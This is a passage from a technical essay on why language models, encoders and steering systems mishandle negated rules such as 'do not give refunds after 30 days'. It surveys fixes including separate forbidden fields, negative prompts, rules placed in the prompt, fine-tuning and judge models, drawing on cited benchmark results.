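Rules can also go into two fields, one for required behavior and one for forbidden behavior. The encoder embeds each field separately, and the network that computes the control signal receives both vectors in a fixed order:

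z = [g(required), g(forbidden)]

"Give refunds after 30 days" then produces a different z in each field, even if the encoder ignores negation. The network has to be retrained to accept two vectors. Its training data should include the same text in both fields, with the opposite correct behavior in each. Otherwise, the network can learn to ignore which field a text came from.

Separate fields don't help with conditions. If an encoder gives "refunds after 30 days" and "refunds within 30 days" similar vectors, the system may suppress both when only the first is forbidden. Exceptions need their own field or a separate rule. People can also make mistakes filling in the form. An entry in the wrong field reverses the rule, and "no late refunds" in the forbidden field is a double negation.

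Image generators already have this feature, called a negative prompt. Someone using Stable Diffusion can type "a street" as the prompt and "cars" as the negative prompt. The generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, it predicts the noise once using the prompt p and once using the negative prompt n, then combines the predictions:

ε(n) + w[ε(p) − ε(n)]

With w = 7.5, a common setting, this equals 7.5ε(p) − 6.5ε(n), so each step moves the image towards a street and away from cars. The encoder never receives the word "no". This usually adds little computation, because these generators normally already make a second prediction with an empty prompt. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues describe earlier systems in which a language model splits a negated request, plans a layout and fills in the negative prompt.

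A developer could likewise subtract the steering vector for forbidden behavior from the one for required behavior. But leaving cars out of a picture is simpler than ruling out an action under certain conditions. Subtracting a vector for "refunds after 30 days" might also stop a customer-service model from explaining the refund policy.

### Letting the larger model read the rule

The most direct repair is to put the rule in the larger model's prompt, either alone or with the control signal, as Program-as-Weights does with its restatement. Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranked 74.0 percent of NevIR pairs correctly without extra training, compared with 40.6 percent for Truong and colleagues' retrained encoder. Llama had the advantage of receiving both passages at once, but the difference is large.

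Adding the rule's text to the prompt loses part of the benefit of using an encoder, because the prompt gets longer and the model has to take the rule into account with every message. If the text and the control signal conflict, the model may not follow the text. A developer can test this by pairing a rule's text with the control signal for the opposite rule to see which one the model follows.

Language models also make mistakes with negation. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model broke this rule in 5 percent of samples when it was unlikely to give the word anyway, and in 44 percent when the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the rule.

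Naming the forbidden word in the instruction sometimes made the word more likely. This happened in 27 percent of failures, but also in 13 percent of successes. In most failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability too little or hardly changed it. Rana suggests affirmative wording, without testing it, and an output filter for critical uses. The task was unusually hard because the model had to avoid the most natural answer in a one-word reply.

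The wording of an ethical question can also change a model's answer. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, asked 23 models whether they agreed with decisions in 14 dilemmas, wording each decision with both "should" and "should not". The table converts their results into rates of agreement. A consistent model's two rates add up to 100 percent.

| Models | Agree with "should", % | Agree with "should not", % | Sum |
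|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 29 | 20 | 49 |
| Eight US commercial models | 25 | 60 | 85 |
| Seven leading Chinese models | 31 | 73 | 104 |

The small open models usually rejected both a decision and its opposite. Elkins and Chun attribute this to the models ignoring the "not", but a tendency to answer "disagree" would produce the same pattern. Either fault would make a model a poor judge of rules.

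Commercial models also differ widely from one another, which averages don't show. Across four phrasings, two of which are only loosely equivalent, the rate at which a model endorsed an action varied by 71 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT-5.1 and 0 for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate varied by 23 points for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 48 for the non-reasoning version, though reasoning helped other models less.

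Newer commercial models also make negation errors. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues added "not" to questions that models had answered correctly and measured how often the models repeated their original answers. Llama 3.1-8B did so 71 percent of the time, Gemma 3-4B 61 percent, and Gemma 3-27B 37 percent. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did so 52 and 40 percent of the time, so the best open model did better than both. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

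Some of these repetitions may be reasonable guesses about what the user meant. People seldom want to know what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a typo. A rule against late refunds has an obvious purpose, so these rates probably overstate how often a capable model would ignore such a rule.

Another test gave very different results for the strongest models. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply a stated meaning of "not" to sets of rules, some of them circular. For example, suppose a repair is free if a replacement is not free, and a replacement is free if a repair is not free. Under one convention, the repair counts as free because it is free in at least one consistent outcome. Under another, it does not count as free because it would have to be free in every consistent outcome. A third convention leaves the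 question undecided.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four conventions tested. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 59 to 74 percent, depending on the convention, and Llama 3-8B scored 31 to 67 percent. More than half of the rule reorderings affected all three open models, although order made no logical difference. The open models are also older, so size isn't the only possible reason for the gap.

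Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes in a test of difficult logic that defined "not" precisely. In a second test, it often gave the same answer to a simple question and its negation, but the question was strange and had no context. A frontier model can probably follow a clear written prohibition most of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer are much less reliable, and many systems use generated adapters to control models of that size.

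Fine-tuning the larger model can help. Yoon and colleagues measured how a "not" changed Gemma 3-12B's scores for possible answers, enlarged that change until a different answer scored highest by a clear margin, and trained the model towards the resulting scores. The share of cases in which the model changed its answer rose from 58 to 97 percent on the training dataset and from 47 to 85 percent on five others. Its average on general tests fell by only 0.4 points.

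Ordinary fine-tuning changed the answers about as often, but the model learned to give the same few replies. On the training dataset, its most common answer rose from 9 to 92 percent of all its answers. Fine-tuning can also damage unrelated skills. When Truong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on their negation and hedging data, its NevIR score rose from 74.0 to 78.1 percent, but its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 75.4 to 67.1 percent.

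### Comparing the rule with the behavior

The developer can run the system on test messages and get a plain account of what it did, such as "The customer asked for a refund after 45 days, and the agent paid it." Another model then judges whether the behavior described complies with the rule. Whoever writes the account shouldn't know the rule, because knowing it could lead them to describe compliance that didn't occur.

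A judge that ignores "not" would miss the very error it is supposed to catch. Testing it on both members of a minimal pair exposes this:

| Rule | "The agent refused the late refund" | "The agent paid the late refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Do not give refunds after 30 days | Complies | Violates |
| Give refunds after 30 days | Violates | Complies |

A judge passes only if all four verdicts are right. A judge that guesses at random would pass one time in 16, and one that ignores the "not" would never pass.

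Questions without negation are easier for the judge. In the image-search test by Sammani and colleagues, the judge's second question was whether the forbidden object was in the picture, and the expected answer was "no". For the refund rule, the question would be "Did the agent pay a refund after 30 days?" Ordinary software can then compare the answer with the one the rule requires.

The study by Yoon and colleagues is good evidence for this approach. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its own answer to about half of the negated questions, but when it judged whether other models had repeated theirs, it agreed with the majority of three people in 100 of 102 decisions. Comparing two answers is evidently much easier for it than answering a negated question.

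Judging whether two texts mean the same thing is harder. The same model agreed with the majority in 85 percent of cases on whether a negated question had kept the original's meaning, and the three people were unanimous in only 77 percent. Checking what the system did is therefore likely to be more reliable than checking whether a rewritten rule keeps its original meaning.

Each check requires running the system and making at least one more model call. A check before deployment finds only the failures that the test messages trigger. A check before every action can stop a wrong refund, but it adds a delay and still depends on the judge's accuracy.

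### Matching repairs to uses

| Use | Repair to try first | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for passages | Train the encoder on varied negations | Weaker ordinary search | The encoder may treat "may" and "must" alike |
| Image filters and CLIP rewards | Score wanted and forbidden content separately | A language model has to split each instruction | The split may be wrong, or the penalty too weak |
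| Gates that compare two texts | Have a capable language model compare them | More time and computation per check | The model may miss a changed condition |
| Generated adapters and steering vectors | Use separate fields and train on reversed pairs | Retraining the generator | Conditions within a field may be lost |
| A fixed list of robot commands | Write affirmative versions and have people check them | Labor for every new command | New objects in the scene can make a rewrite wrong |
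| A few important rules for a capable model | Put the text in the prompt beside the control signal | Longer prompts | The two may conflict |
| A small model that has to obey prohibitions | Use affirmative rules and filter the output | Extra checks on every answer | The filter may miss paraphrases |
| Payments and other actions that are hard to undo | Have a judge check each action first | Delay and another model call | The judge may be wrong |
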